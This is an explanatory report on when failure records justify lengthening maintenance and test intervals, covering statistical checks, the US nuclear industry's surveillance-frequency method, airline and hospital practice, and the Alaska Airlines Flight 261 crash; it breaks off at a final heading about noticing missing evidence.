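Bunea describes statistical tests that an analyst should run before pooling data from different units. One checks whether event counts differ too much between units for the units to be alike. Another checks whether failures cluster in calendar time, as they might after a bad batch of grease, because clustered failures are not independent. In one analysis of offshore gas turbines, Bunea used data from only one installation to keep the data as uniform as possible, which made the sample smaller.

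A test for differences between the shutdown valves and the others would work well if the count included the six failures. If all 500 valves were equally likely to stick, the chance that all six failures would fall among the fifty shutdown valves is one in a million. But if the model has missed the six notes, both groups have zero failures and the test would find no difference. The pooled limit would then be 0.0006 a year, one-twentieth of the rate calculated from the six notes.

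### Data that can tell the explanations apart

The most useful evidence is often the as-found reading, which the technician takes before adjusting anything. Suppose a pressure transmitter can drift by up to 1% before it becomes unsafe. A hundred passes show only that each transmitter was within that limit. A hundred readings clustered around 0.1% after a year show that drift is well below the limit, which is why nuclear plants use as-found readings when they apply for longer calibration intervals. If the readings clustered around 0.9%, every transmitter would still pass, but a longer interval would be a mistake.

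The site could check whether the readings were preventing failures by cutting open the 16 compressor bearings that technicians have already removed. If 14 had cracks, the readings were preventing failures, and if only one did, the limit is too strict. Reliabilityweb suggests testing removed parts to see how much life they had left, and notes that a standard RCM analysis would not produce this task. Someone therefore has to request the tests before the parts are scrapped.

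Tests that ran late can help show whether valves stick at a higher rate when they are tested less often. At a steady rate of 0.012 a year, about 0.3% of valves should be stuck after a three-month gap and 1.2% after a year, so 200 tests would find an average of 0.6 stuck valves after three months and 2.4 after a year. If a plant found eight stuck valves in 200 tests that ran nine months late, it would have reason to suspect that regular movement keeps the valves free. The reason for the delay matters too, since supervisors may postpone tests on the valves they trust most. A language model could help by searching the notes for those reasons.

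This only works if the recorded dates are true. The Reliabilityweb article gives a first-hand account of a British utility that regularly reported completing 100% of its scheduled maintenance, when the real figure was around 25%. The technicians had skipped most of the tasks because they judged them useless or harmful. They may have been right, and years of operation with a quarter of the maintenance would have been valuable evidence for cutting it. But anyone who analysed the records would have credited the equipment's performance to the full maintenance schedule.

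Comparing sites that use different intervals can also help, as long as the equipment and its duties match. The comparison in Wood's material, between a mine, an oil and gas company and a refinery, fell well short of that. A better comparison would follow one model of valve, in the same kind of gas, at sites within one company, before and after each site changed its interval.

The best comparison is one that the company plans in advance. *Reliability Applied to Maintenance* (Sherwin, 1979) describes four studies of process plants. In two of them, the plant changed its maintenance policy and Sherwin observed what happened to the types and frequency of failures. If a company also chooses at random which items get the longer interval, it avoids the problem of the slurry pumps, because good and bad items are equally likely to end up in either group.

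Such a trial has to be large when failures are rare. If the plant tested 25 of its valves quarterly and 25 annually for five years, it could expect 1.5 stuck valves in the quarterly group and, if annual testing doubled the failure rate, three in the annual group. The plant could not distinguish that difference from chance. The trial would need roughly 1,500 valve-years in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. That would take this plant sixty years, but an operator with 1,000 similar valves could do it in three.

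A company can also cut checks by inspecting a sample. The US Navy's older practice was to send every aircraft to a depot every few years for disassembly and inspection. For the F/A-18 fighter, it planned to have the depot examine only a representative sample each year to monitor the fleet's condition (Rose, 1984, *The Development of Scheduled Maintenance Programs for Naval Aircraft*). Rose expected enormous savings, but warned that whether a fleet can switch to sampling depends on its original design.

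Sampling works well for deterioration that the whole fleet shares, such as corrosion or fatigue, but it works badly for the shutdown valves. Testing ten of the fifty valves would improve the estimate of the failure rate, but it would not find a stuck valve among the other forty.

### When a long clean history is enough

Some clean records justify doing less maintenance. A check can't have prevented a failure if it has never led anyone to clean, adjust, repair or replace anything and doesn't itself keep the equipment working by moving it. With no early repairs to argue about, the low and high ends of the range are the same.

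Suppose a site has 200 level switches and has tested each one once a year for ten years. Technicians test each switch with real liquid before they touch it, and record the result. All 2,000 tests succeed, and nobody has scrapped a switch or had to adjust anything. The upper limit on the failure rate is 3.0 ÷ 2,000 = 0.0015 a year. An owner who accepts an unavailability of 0.002 could then test every 32 months.

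To work out how much clean experience is needed, an owner divides 3.0 by the highest acceptable failure rate. Annual tests of the shutdown valves would be justified only if the failure rate were below 0.004 a year, and showing that takes 750 valve-years without a failure. The plant would reach that total in 15 years if its valves had never stuck. Experience from other sites could shorten the wait, but only if their valves are the same type, do the same job and are a similar age.

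Failures that operators notice right away need less scrutiny. If a stopped cooling fan triggers an alarm within a minute, ten years without an alarm is good evidence that the fan has kept running. The company would still need to find out whether anyone had been replacing worn fan belts during those years.

Even the owner of the level switches would be extrapolating, because no switch in the record has gone more than a year without moving. If the owner first extended the test interval to 18 months and kept recording the results, any tendency to stick might show up before the interval was extended to 32 months.

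## How do regulated industries approve longer intervals?

Someone has to approve a longer interval, even when the record is as good as that of the 200 level switches. American nuclear plants have a detailed public procedure for this decision. It requires more than a clean record, but can allow a longer interval despite a past failure.

A nuclear plant's licence includes technical specifications, which are legally binding rules for running the plant. These include the checks, called surveillances, that the plant must do on its safety equipment. *Technical Specification Surveillance Requirement Frequency Improvements in Nuclear Power Plants* (Nguyen and Kitzmiller, 2016) gives examples that range from checking the water level in a tank every 12 hours to checking every ten years that spray nozzles are clear.

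Each plant's licence once fixed these intervals, so a plant that wanted a longer one had to apply to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for an amendment. Plants now set most of the intervals themselves, as long as they follow *Risk-Informed Method for Control of Surveillance Frequencies* (2007), a method written by the industry's trade body, NEI, and approved by the NRC. By early 2022, every operating reactor in the US had permission to use it.

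The licence still specifies the test, so a plant can't use this method to drop a check or make it easier to pass. The NRC's notice in the Federal Register (2009) also excludes checks that follow a particular event, checks whose timing depends on the equipment's condition, and checks that another programme already controls.

### Before the calculation

A plant may want a longer interval to save money, shorten an outage, or reduce workers' radiation dose or equipment wear. Before it considers the equipment, it has to search its past commitments to the NRC, because it may have promised years ago to keep a certain interval in order to settle a different problem. If it can't change that promise without the NRC's approval, the process stops. A language model given only work orders would have no information about such a promise.

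The plant then chooses a new interval, usually one step up the standard sequence of monthly, quarterly, six-monthly and annual. NEI suggests making bigger changes in phases. The proposal to move the fifty shutdown valves from quarterly to annual testing skips the six-monthly step.

*Technical Specification Surveillance Interval Extension Using Self-Diagnostics* (Muhlheim, Coles and colleagues, 2023) describes doubling the interval as the usual maximum, but plants don't always follow this convention. The extension files that one utility showed the researchers contained proposals to go from 184 days to 18 months, about three times as long.

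Engineers then review evidence that may not fit into a risk calculation, such as the test history, experience at other plants, the manufacturer's recommendation and the interval in industry codes. They consider whether the equipment works in a harsh environment and whether any other test exercises it. They also ask whether the current test gives early warning of a fault that could disable several devices at once.

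One item on the list requires the engineers to judge how far the test itself keeps the equipment working, for instance by lubricating bearings or wiping oxide off electrical contacts, and to limit the interval accordingly. The valve records couldn't settle whether regular movement keeps the fifty valves from sticking, but if it does, the engineers should notice during this review.

### Calculating the added risk

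Each plant has a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that combines the failure probabilities of its equipment to estimate how often serious accidents would happen. Engineers use it to calculate how much a longer interval would add to two risks. One is damage to the reactor core. The other is a large early release, in which a lot of radioactive material escapes before people nearby can evacuate. NEI sets these limits:

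| Limit on the added risk per year | Core damage | Large early release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One change of interval | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 million |
| All changes together | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million |
| One change, where the risk model doesn't cover the equipment directly | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 million |

A plant that relies on the limits for all changes together must also show that its total risk is below 1 in 10,000 a year for core damage and 1 in 100,000 a year for a large early release.

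These reactor limits don't apply to a gas plant, but they give an idea of how strict the method is. Annual testing would raise the expected number of unprotected demands on the fifty valves from 0.0075 to 0.03 a year, an increase of 0.0225. The added risk of a disaster would stay below one in a million a year only if fewer than one in 22,500 unprotected demands ended in disaster.

The calculation uses the same unavailability formula as before, so engineers must separate failures that develop over time from those caused by operating the device. A plant needs data or engineering analysis to justify counting any failures as caused by operation. If it can't distinguish the two kinds, it must treat all failures as developing over time, which gives the largest calculated increase in risk. Under this method, a company would need evidence to argue that the valves fail 0.003 times per test regardless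 of the interval.

The engineers also have to raise their estimate of the probability of common-cause failures, usually in the same proportion. This probability can depend on the timing of the tests as well as their frequency. Suppose two valves protect the same line and a plant tests each once a year. If it tests both on the same day, a fault that disables both goes unnoticed for six months on average. If it tests them six months apart, the next test of either valve will reveal the fault after three months on average, provided that the plant then checks the other valve too.

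In the earlier example, where 12% of failures disabled both valves, testing both on the same day each year gave a shared-cause unavailability of 720 in a million. Staggering the tests would cut this to 360 in a million without adding a test, but that is still twice the 180 in a million for testing both on the same day each quarter.

### What the limits leave out

A risk limit covers only the kinds of harm it measures, as Nguyen and Kitzmiller's worked example shows. A reactor's containment building has sprays that help clean the air after an accident, and a separate system adds a chemical that helps them remove radioactive iodine. They assess a proposal to test the chemical system's valves every 36 months instead of every 18.

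The additive does nothing to prevent core damage. It also doesn't affect whether a release counts as large, because that depends on the size of the leak, not on its iodine content. Nguyen and Kitzmiller conclude that the longer interval adds nothing to either risk and is acceptable. But removing iodine is one of the system's main purposes, and neither risk measure covers it. Any argument for keeping the shorter interval would have to come from the rest of the review, which their paper doesn't discuss.

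Some small changes can also be left out of the total. If the risk model doesn't cover a piece of equipment directly, engineers can make a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the added risk. If the result is below 1 in 10 million a year for core damage and 1 in 100 million for a large early release, the change doesn't count towards the limit for all changes together. A hundred changes just under the core damage threshold would add almost 1 in 100,000 a year, the entire limit, without being counted.

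That is a worst case, and many changes add far less risk. In the files that Muhlheim and colleagues reviewed, the added risk of core damage was below about 1 in 100 million a year. Still, a company that used a language model to propose hundreds of small cuts would have good reason to keep a running total of the risk they add.

### Testing the calculation

The engineers then repeat the calculation with the failure rate three times as high. NEI chose this factor because the 95% upper limit on the failure rate for typical equipment is roughly 2.5 to 3.5 times the average. The engineers also can't assume that staff would correct a failure during an accident, for example by forcing a stuck valve open by hand.

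If tripling the failure rate takes the risk over the limit, the plant can still extend the interval, as long as the original result was within the limit and the engineers give reasons for their confidence. They might have evidence from similar equipment that the longer interval won't affect reliability.

Tripling the rate also does little to correct for failures that are missing from the count. Suppose the valve records show no failures. Three times zero is zero, so analysts often add half a failure to the count, as Muhlheim and colleagues do for a digital protection system. The estimated rate is then 0.5 ÷ 500 = 0.001 failures per valve-year, and tripling it gives 0.003. With the six stuck valves in the count, the same formula gives 6.5 ÷ 500 = 0.013. The tripled rate, which is meant to be pessimistic, is therefore less than a quarter of the rate that the full record supports.

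The digital system checks itself continuously, and according to the utility's records, these checks or alert operators caught over 90% of the failures. The records can't include failures that nobody has found, so the true share may be lower. This matters because a plant might want to use the 90% figure to justify fewer manual tests. Muhlheim and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't estimate the true share without the manufacturer's confidential design information.

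### Who decides

The results go to a panel that includes a risk engineer, the plant's test coordinator, a specialist in the equipment, and managers from engineering, maintenance and operations. The panel can approve the interval, approve it with comments the plant must resolve, or reject it. The plant keeps the evidence and the reasons so the NRC can audit them.

NEI calls this the Independent Decisionmaking Panel, but its members come from the plant's own staff. *Surveillance Frequency Control Program Implementing Insights* (Li and Billings, 2018) reports that at the Callaway plant in Missouri, the operations manager who chaired the panel also led the project to lengthen intervals. The paper found that having a manager in charge helped the project get the staff it needed. It also meant that the person responsible for making the programme productive led the panel that was supposed to turn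 down unsound proposals.

Site staff can be a good choice because they know the equipment and will be working next to it if they get the decision wrong. An outside reviewer might not know, for instance, that technicians routinely free a stuck valve before they record a pass. But a plant that wanted an independent opinion would have to add someone from outside to this panel.

### After the change

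A plant has to keep monitoring equipment after it lengthens the interval. Failures are too rare for failure rates to be a good guide in the short term, so NEI recommends measurements that change sooner, which for valves are opening and closing times. If technicians don't already time the fifty valves, they would have to start before the interval changed.

If a test fails after an extension, the plant has to assess whether the longer interval contributed. If it did, the panel must go back to the previous interval. The rule is sensible but can be hard to apply. A technician who finds a stuck valve after a year can't tell from the valve alone whether it stuck in the second week, in which case quarterly tests would also have found it stuck, or in the tenth month, after sitting still for too long. A gradual rise in closing times would help settle the question.

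The plant also reviews the extensions periodically, including when it updates its risk model. It can keep the assumptions from the original application or replace them with data collected since, but NEI warns that collecting enough data may take several years.

### Extending the interval again

A plant that has already lengthened an interval under this method must wait for consecutive successful tests before lengthening it again. It needs three if the current interval is six months or less, and two if it is longer.

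This is very weak statistical evidence. If a device has a probability p of failing each test, its probability of passing three in a row is (1 − p)³, which equals 0.05 when p = 0.63. Three passes therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure probabilities above about 63%. For two passes, the figure is 78%. A device that failed half of its tests would still have a one-in-eight chance of passing three in a row.

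The rule works better when each round covers many similar devices. If the plant tested its fifty valves every six months, three clean rounds would mean 150 passes, enough to rule out failure probabilities above about 2%. But at the true rate of 0.012 failures per valve-year, only about 0.6% of the valves would be stuck at each test, and the plant would have a 41% chance of three clean rounds. If it got them, it could propose annual testing after 18 months.

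So the passes can't justify the next extension by themselves. Requiring them makes the plant wait, which gives an obvious problem a chance to appear, but the main justification has to come from the risk calculation and the engineers' review. NEI also sets no minimum number of passes for the first extension.

Even this short wait doesn't apply to a change that the panel has approved in phases. Early in the Covid pandemic, the industry's Technical Specifications Task Force added in *Guidance on Evaluating One-Time Surveillance Frequency Changes* (2020) that a panel could also approve a single late test without the required passes if it had a technical justification. A plant might need this when it can't run a test until it repairs a broken part.

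### Instruments that drift

For instruments, plants can use much better evidence than a count of passed checks. In the early 1990s, better reactor fuel allowed plants to run for 24 months between refuelling outages. But plants did many of their calibrations during those outages, and their licences required those calibrations every 18 months. The NRC's *Changes in Technical Specification Surveillance Intervals to Accommodate a 24-Month Fuel Cycle* (1991), usually known as Generic Letter 91-04, explains what a plant had to show to get the longer interval.

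A plant has to work out how far its instruments drift. It compares the as-left reading, which the technician records at the end of one calibration, with the as-found reading at the start of the next. If a pressure transmitter read 0.1% high when the technician left it and 0.5% high 18 months later, it drifted by 0.4%. The plant has to do this separately for each make, model and range of instrument, and for each use.

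If instruments have drifted beyond their limits on more than rare occasions, the plant shouldn't lengthen the interval. Otherwise, it projects the drift forward. For a 24-month interval, the projection must cover 30 months, because plants can run a test late by up to a quarter of the interval. The same allowance would let an annual valve test slip to 15 months, raising the valve's unavailability from 0.006 to 0.0075.

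The projection depends on how the instrument drifts. Suppose a plant's transmitters drift by up to 0.7% in 18 months and become unsafe at 1%. If they drift steadily in one direction, the projected drift at 30 months is 0.7 × 30 ÷ 18 = 1.17%, which is over the limit. If they drift up and down at random, the drift grows with the square root of time, and the projection is 0.7 × √(30 ÷ 18) = 0.90%, which is within the limit. Every transmitter would pass its 18-month calibration in both cases, so a record of passes wouldn't help the plant choose between them.

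If a plant's instruments would drift too far over the longer interval, the plant can change the reading at which the safety system acts, to leave more room for error, or redo the safety analysis. It also has to confirm that operators could still shut the reactor down safely with the less accurate instruments, and that its test procedures use the right limits. Afterwards, it has to keep checking whether the actual drift matches the projection.

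Entergy's *Instrument Performance Monitoring and Drift Trending and Analysis* (2013) gives engineers at its Grand Gulf plant in Mississippi six months after each refuelling outage to enter the as-found and as-left readings in a database, and nine months to finish analysing them. Staff must report a reading outside the expected range even if the technician was able to recalibrate the instrument. If most instruments of one model drift more than expected, the engineers look for a cause and consider a shorter interval.

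The 1991 letter was less strict about other tests that plants did at each outage. A plant had to conclude that a longer interval would have little effect on safety and confirm that its records didn't contradict this, but it didn't have to calculate the effect on each system. The NRC reasoned that plants had backup equipment and did other tests between outages.

The NRC was more careful with steam generators, where thousands of thin tubes separate radioactive water from clean water. A plant could go up to 30 months between inspections if it had examined more tubes the last time. If either of the last two inspections had found moderate damage, the plant also had to show that the tubes would hold until the next one, and to accept a lower limit on leakage, 100 gallons a day instead of a typical 500. If the tubes had fallen into the worst category in either inspection, the plant couldn't have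 the extra time. This approach could work well elsewhere. A company that wants to inspect something less often could offer to inspect it more thoroughly, or to act on smaller signs of trouble.

### Two extensions in six years

The nuclear method takes a lot of work. Li and Billings report that Callaway got approval to use it in July 2011 but had lengthened only two intervals by December 2017. In 2014 the plant lengthened the interval for a weekly inspection of large batteries, and in 2016 the interval for a test of the devices that trigger a reactor shutdown. It had drafted its analysis for a third in 2012 and expected to finish in 2018.

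Most of the reasons Li and Billings give are organisational. Collecting the data took several departments, and the risk engineers had to run the programme as well as do the calculations until Callaway gave the administrative work to someone else. Other operators had similar trouble. NextEra found that staff at its plants didn't understand the process well. The Palo Verde plant in Arizona and its partners were short of people to write and review the evaluations. But Li and Billings also mention one consultant who had worked on about a hundred evaluations, so Callaway's pace wasn't universal.

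Wood, by comparison, says it can deliver revised maintenance strategies for large portfolios of equipment in 6 to 12 weeks. Much of that equipment is presumably less critical than a reactor's safety systems, so a quicker review may be reasonable. But a review of protective equipment that takes a few weeks raises the question of which nuclear steps the company did faster and which it left out. A language model could speed up the search through old test records, but new records would still take as long to collect.

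In the third Callaway analysis, the extra work also lowered the estimated risk of a longer interval. The analysis covered the system that starts the emergency equipment, which had a single test for many functions. The 2012 draft estimated the added risk of core damage at 0.75 in a million a year, three quarters of the limit. A specialist in the system then split the test into smaller ones, so that the longer interval wouldn't affect several of the functions. By 2018 the estimate had fallen to 0.41 in a million, and the estimated added risk of a large early release had fallen by 96%.

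Palo Verde had the opposite problem. Several tests can cover the same component, so extending each test's interval could make the risk model count the same change more than once. Software that treated every type of work order as a separate check could make a worse mistake, using one test to justify dropping another on the same valve and then using the second to justify dropping the first.

### What the regulator checks

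The NRC doesn't approve each new interval, but its inspectors check a sample of tests. NRC's *Testing and Maintenance of Equipment Important to Risk* (2026), in effect since July, sets a minimum of 30 to 35 samples a year for most sites, covering routine tests and tests after maintenance. It advises inspectors to consider including tests whose intervals the plant has changed. For those, inspectors check whether the plant followed the steps of NEI's method, but they don't have to review the plant's risk calculations in depth.

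They do have to watch for what the NRC calls unacceptable preconditioning, which means altering equipment before or during a test in a way that helps it pass. This can hide the equipment's as-found condition. Wiping each gas detector's filter before the test, as the technician did, would be a clear example. The NRC also counts failures found outside scheduled tests. Under that rule, reports from Buncefield staff that the high-level switch didn't work would have outweighed the test records.

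The nuclear industry has pushed for more freedom to set its own intervals. NEI's *NRC Grants Plants Flexibility in Maintenance Checks* describes a dispute that ended with the NRC withdrawing a violation and agreeing that plants could decide how often to do their own maintenance checks. NEI says that 270 changes would otherwise have needed another internal review, with little benefit to safety. The Technical Specifications Task Force's *Expand the Applicability of the Surveillance Frequency Control Program* (2022), a separate proposal, lists its benefit as "Allows Less Stringent Testing". The industry was still revising that proposal in 2025.

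Neither NEI's method nor the NRC's 2026 inspection procedure mentions AI. A plant that used a language model to gather the evidence would still have to take the proposal through every step, and its panel would still be responsible for the decision.

### Airlines and hospitals

Airlines start from a maintenance schedule that manufacturers, operators and regulators develop together for each type of aircraft. They use a method called MSG-3, which follows the logic of reliability-centred maintenance. A US airline with an approved reliability programme can then lengthen many intervals based on its own experience. But it needs specific approval from the FAA to lengthen the intervals for airworthiness limitations, which are mandatory inspections and replacement times.

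American hospitals start from the manufacturer's maintenance instructions. In 2013 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that sets conditions for hospitals in its insurance programmes, allowed them to depart from these instructions for much of their equipment if qualified staff had assessed the risk to patients. The agency excluded imaging equipment, medical lasers and new equipment without enough maintenance history.

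All three systems let operators learn from their own records, but do not let them make every decision themselves. The exceptions include a nuclear plant's test content and any interval it has promised the regulator to keep, an airline's airworthiness limitations, and the maintenance of a hospital's lasers and scanners. A company outside these industries could make a similar list of exceptions before giving a language model its work orders, and the fifty shutdown valves would be strong candidates for it.

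## What went wrong with the extended intervals behind the Alaska Airlines crash?

On 31 January 2000, Alaska Airlines flight 261, an MD-83 flying from Puerto Vallarta in Mexico to San Francisco and Seattle, crashed into the Pacific off California, killing all 88 people on board. The threads had worn off a nut that holds the tailplane in position. Over the previous 12 years the airline had greased that nut less and less often, and it had also lengthened the interval between checks for wear. The FAA had approved both of these longer intervals, which contributed to the crash.

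In its accident report, *Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean, Alaska Airlines Flight 261* (2003), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) tried to trace the evidence behind every interval extension. Companies rarely publish such evidence, so the case is useful here even though no language model had any part in the decisions.

### A nut designed to wear

The tailplane is the small horizontal wing at the tail, and tilting it pushes the aircraft's nose up or down. On the MD-80 family, which includes the MD-83, electric motors turn a long steel screw through a fixed nut, and the screw raises or lowers the front edge of the tailplane. The nut is made of bronze, which is softer than steel, and the FAA's *Alaska Airlines Flight 261, N963AS* describes it as the intended wear point. Grease slows the wear. In laboratory tests for the investigation, dry bronze wore about ten times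 as fast as greased bronze.

Mechanics estimate the wear by measuring the end play, which is how far the screw can shift inside the nut. They pull down on the tailplane with a special tool and read the movement off a dial gauge. A new nut has 0.003 to 0.010 inch of end play. The manufacturer expected wear to add about 0.001 inch per 1,000 flight hours. Airlines had to replace the part if end play exceeded 0.040 inch, or about a millimetre. The NTSB later calculated that the threads would start to give way at about 0.093 inch of wear.

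The end-play check is an inspection for wear, so its interval should depend on the P-F interval, the time from detectable wear to failure.

### How the intervals grew

The aircraft's certification documents of 1964 called for greasing every 300 to 350 flight hours. The manufacturer's first maintenance plan relaxed this to 600 to 900 hours, and a new plan in 1996 relaxed it to 3,600. For the end-play check, the manufacturer first recommended 3,600 hours and later 7,000 or 7,200 hours, or 30 months if that came sooner. Alaska Airlines set its own intervals:

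| Date | Greasing | End-play check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 1985 | 700 hours | 5,000 hours |
| March 1987 | 500 hours | Unchanged |
| July 1988 | 1,000 hours | 26 months (about 6,400 hours) |
| February 1991 | 1,200 hours | Unchanged |
| December 1994 | 1,600 hours | Unchanged |
| April 1996 | Unchanged | 30 months (about 9,550 hours) |
| July 1996 | 8 months (about 2,550 hours) | Unchanged |
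| April 2000, after the crash | 650 hours | 2,000 hours |

Several of these changes came about because airlines bundle maintenance tasks into packages, such as the small, frequent A check. In 1988 Alaska scheduled the greasing for every eighth A check, which meant every 1,000 hours because A checks came every 125 hours. It then moved the A checks to every 150 hours and later to every 200. The greasing was still due at every eighth A check, but that now meant every 1,600 hours. A reviewer, or a language model, that compared only the wording of the instructions would have found no change.

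The end-play check was due at every second C check throughout. Its interval almost doubled because the C checks moved further apart.

The airline also switched from counting flight hours to counting months, although this kind of wear depends on flying. The interval grew by 15% in months, from 26 to 30, but by about half in flight hours, because Alaska was also flying its aircraft more. This took it well past the manufacturer's limit of 7,200 flight hours. Alaska was the only US airline with no flight-hour limit on either task.

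### What "demonstrated reliability" meant

The NTSB could not determine what evidence, if any, the airline had presented to justify extending the greasing interval in 1988, 1991 and 1994. It also found no documentation for the 1988 extension of the end-play check interval, although that change would have needed the FAA's approval.

More is known about April 1996, when the airline lengthened the interval between C checks. Its director of reliability testified that staff had picked five aircraft from a fleet of about 40 and reviewed every unexpected fault mechanics had recorded during those aircraft's C checks. The FAA approved the change about a month later, although nobody had considered the end-play check separately.

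The review did find that two greasing jobs, on the wing doors and the elevator hinges, had enough faults to need shorter intervals. But it could find only problems that mechanics had written up. Until July 2000 airlines didn't have to record an end-play reading that was within limits, so a nut with 0.038 inch of end play could leave the same record as a new one. Five aircraft is also a small sample. After the crash, investigators found that three of Alaska's 34 MD-80s, including the one that crashed, had nuts that wore too fast. A random sample of five aircraft from that fleet would miss all three about 61% of the time.

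When Alaska Airlines extended its greasing interval in July 1996, it cited the manufacturer's new figure of 3,600 hours, and the FAA inspector assigned to the airline accepted it. That figure came from an industry group with an FAA chairman, which had also extended a whole C-check package without analysing each task. The chairman testified that reliability data from airlines and the manufacturer supported the longer interval. But the group had not considered the earlier recommendation of 600 to 900 hours, and the manufacturer's design engineers did not know about the change. Alaska was therefore relying on a manufacturer's recommendation that was based partly on airlines' own experience.

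The Seattle Times' *Many airlines lubricated jackscrews more often than Alaska* reported that, after the crash, Alaska attributed its long greasing interval to "demonstrated reliability". This seems to have meant that the records showed no trouble. According to its parts-tracking records, the airline had not replaced the screw and nut on any MD-80 until 1999.

That was weak evidence for a longer interval, partly because normal wear is slow. A nut that started with 0.007 inch of end play would take 33,000 flight hours, or around ten years, to reach the limit. Alaska had also been greasing every 1,600 hours for only 19 months when it moved to 2,550. End-play checks were 26 months apart, so if they were spread evenly over the fleet, about a quarter of the aircraft would have had no check in that time.

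NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2003), a letter to the FAA, states the general principle that "the absence of maintenance history should not be considered adequate justification" for extending the interval of a critical task.

There was better evidence for a smaller extension. In 1991 the manufacturer published a survey in which DC-9 operators greased this mechanism every 1,329 hours on average and reported wear of 0.0011 inch per 1,000 hours, close to normal. Individual nuts could have worn faster than this average. The investigators found no similar measurements for greasing every 2,550 hours.

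### A reading at the limit

On 27 September 1997, at the last end-play check before the crash, a mechanic and an inspector measured 0.040 inch. At the normal wear rate, the end play should have been about 0.025 inch after the 17,699 hours the aircraft had flown. The mechanic and inspector planned to replace the nut. The inspector later told investigators that the reading was on the edge, "especially if you got another two years before you're going to check it again".

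Three days later, a lead mechanic on another shift crossed out the plan because the reading was within the limit, and ordered a recheck, which gave 0.033 inch five times in a row. The aircraft went back into service.

The mechanic followed the rule, but the rule didn't depend on when the next check was due. Even at the normal rate of wear, a nut at 0.033 inch would pass the limit after 7,000 hours, and the next check could be 9,550 hours away. Before American nuclear plants adopt a longer interval, they have to project how far an instrument will drift by the end of it. A similar projection would have ruled out leaving this nut until the next check, whichever of the two readings was right.

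The NTSB estimated that the nut wore by an average of 0.012 inch per 1,000 hours between the check and the crash, 12 times the expected rate, though the rate may have varied. By the time of the crash, about 90% of the thread thickness had worn away.

Another airline had already reported fast wear in 1990, in a DC-9 nut that wore at 0.0057 inch per 1,000 hours, and Alaska's maintenance department received a letter from the manufacturer that mentioned the case. At that rate, a nut that just passed its check at 0.040 inch would reach 0.093 inch in about 9,300 hours, slightly before Alaska's next check was due. The 0.093 figure dates from after the crash, so the airline could not have done this exact calculation in 1996. But anyone who analysed the end-play check as a separate task would have needed to find out how much wear the threads could withstand.

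### How the two extensions combined

Greasing less often made a botched job more dangerous. On most of Alaska's MD-80s, the grease apparently lasted the full 2,550 hours between greasings under the 1996 schedule, since otherwise nuts across the fleet would have worn quickly. Under the 1987 schedule of greasing every 500 hours, mechanics could therefore have botched four greasings in a row while the last good application still worked. Under the 1996 schedule, a single botched greasing could leave the nut dry.

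According to maintenance records, mechanics greased the nut in June 1998, January 1999 and September 1999. The NTSB concluded that they had missed or botched the last of these jobs and probably at least one other. Investigators found no effective grease on the threads, and the passage that should have carried fresh grease to them contained a dry, claylike residue. The mechanic responsible for the September job said it took about an hour, while Boeing, which had taken over the manufacturer, estimated 4.5 person-hours.

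After that, the airline's main chance of finding the wear was an end-play check. Under the manufacturer's flight-hour limit, a check would have been due 1,800 to 2,000 flight hours before the crash. Under Alaska's old 26-month limit, it would have been due in late November 1999, about two months before the crash. Under the 30-month limit, it was due in March 2000, after the crash.

The check could be off by up to 0.030 inch. But if the nut wore steadily, it would have had more than 0.1 inch of end play by the time the manufacturer's limit required a check, so an error of that size could not have hidden the problem.

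Alaska extended the intervals for both greasing and wear checks within about three months, but each extension depended on the other task being done well and often. Greasing less often is easier to defend if frequent checks will catch a nut that wears quickly, as is checking less often if frequent greasing keeps the wear slow.

The same thing could happen to the fifty shutdown valves if the plant greased them less often and also moved to annual tests. If less greasing doubled the valves' failure rate, a reviewer who looked at each change separately would find that the first doubled their unavailability and the second quadrupled it, but together the changes would multiply it by eight.

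### Other causes

The NTSB found that insufficient lubrication caused the wear, and it listed the two interval extensions as contributing factors. Shorter intervals would not have helped if mechanics had done the work badly every time.

The design also contributed to the crash. The nut had two sets of threads so that one could hold if the other broke. But both carried the load and wore down together, much as one shared cause can disable two valves on the same line. The designers had not considered what would happen if all the threads failed, and the aircraft had no fail-safe to hold the tailplane in that case.

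In The Seattle Times' *NTSB blames Alaska, FAA in Flight 261 crash*, the FAA's spokeswoman defended the intervals as "well within industry norms" and said that similar intervals had not caused problems at other airlines. Inspections after the crash gave some support to her claim about greasing. According to The Seattle Times, US Airways greased every 2,500 hours, as Alaska did, and none of its 62 aircraft had a reportable problem, while six of Alaska's 34 did. Hawaiian Airlines greased more often, every 1,000 hours, and had problems on three of its 15 aircraft.

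So a long greasing interval can work, presumably when mechanics do the job properly. The defence is less convincing for the end-play check, because Alaska's interval for it was the second longest of any operator of these aircraft.

One crash also can't show how often extended intervals are unsafe, because that estimate would have to count the harmless extensions too. Investigators studied these two because the aircraft crashed, and they don't hold public hearings about extensions that did no harm.

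### What the investigators wanted and what the FAA changed

On 11 February 2000, within two weeks of the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to grease the screw and nut and look for metal shavings every 650 flight hours, and to check the end play every 2,000 flight hours. In July it also required them to report their end-play readings.

The NTSB asked the FAA to find existing interval extensions on critical parts that lacked an engineering justification, and to have those intervals changed. For new extensions, airlines would have to submit technical data for each task, even if the task was part of a package, and get written agreement from the FAA's certification engineers as well as the local inspector. Intervals would have to allow for a missed or badly done job, which for this nut meant at least two chances to find the wear before it became dangerous. The NTSB also wanted airlines to keep all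 end-play readings permanently and use them to calculate each aircraft's wear rate.

The readings that airlines now had to report also made it possible to test the check. NTSB collected 3,174 of them from 1,493 aircraft. If the check were reliable, an aircraft with a high reading should have had a high one the next time too, because normal wear adds only about 0.002 inch in 2,000 hours. But the correlation between successive readings was only 0.55 for the first pair and 0.42 for the second, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Airlines had relied on this check since the late 1960s without anyone validating it.

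The NTSB also doubted that checking every 2,000 hours was often enough. On one Hawaiian Airlines DC-9, grit in the grease had worn a nut at 0.015 inch per 1,000 hours. If a nut barely passed a check and then wore at that rate, its wear would reach about 0.069 inch by the next check. If mechanics missed that check, the wear would reach 0.099 inch by the following one, past the point where the threads start to give way.

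The FAA replied that a nut worn beyond 0.080 inch could still safely carry the load, and that mechanics would probably notice metal shavings at one of the 650-hour inspections. It also had recent measurements of close to normal wear from a large MD-80 operator that greased about every 940 hours.

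## Can models and human reviewers notice evidence that is missing?

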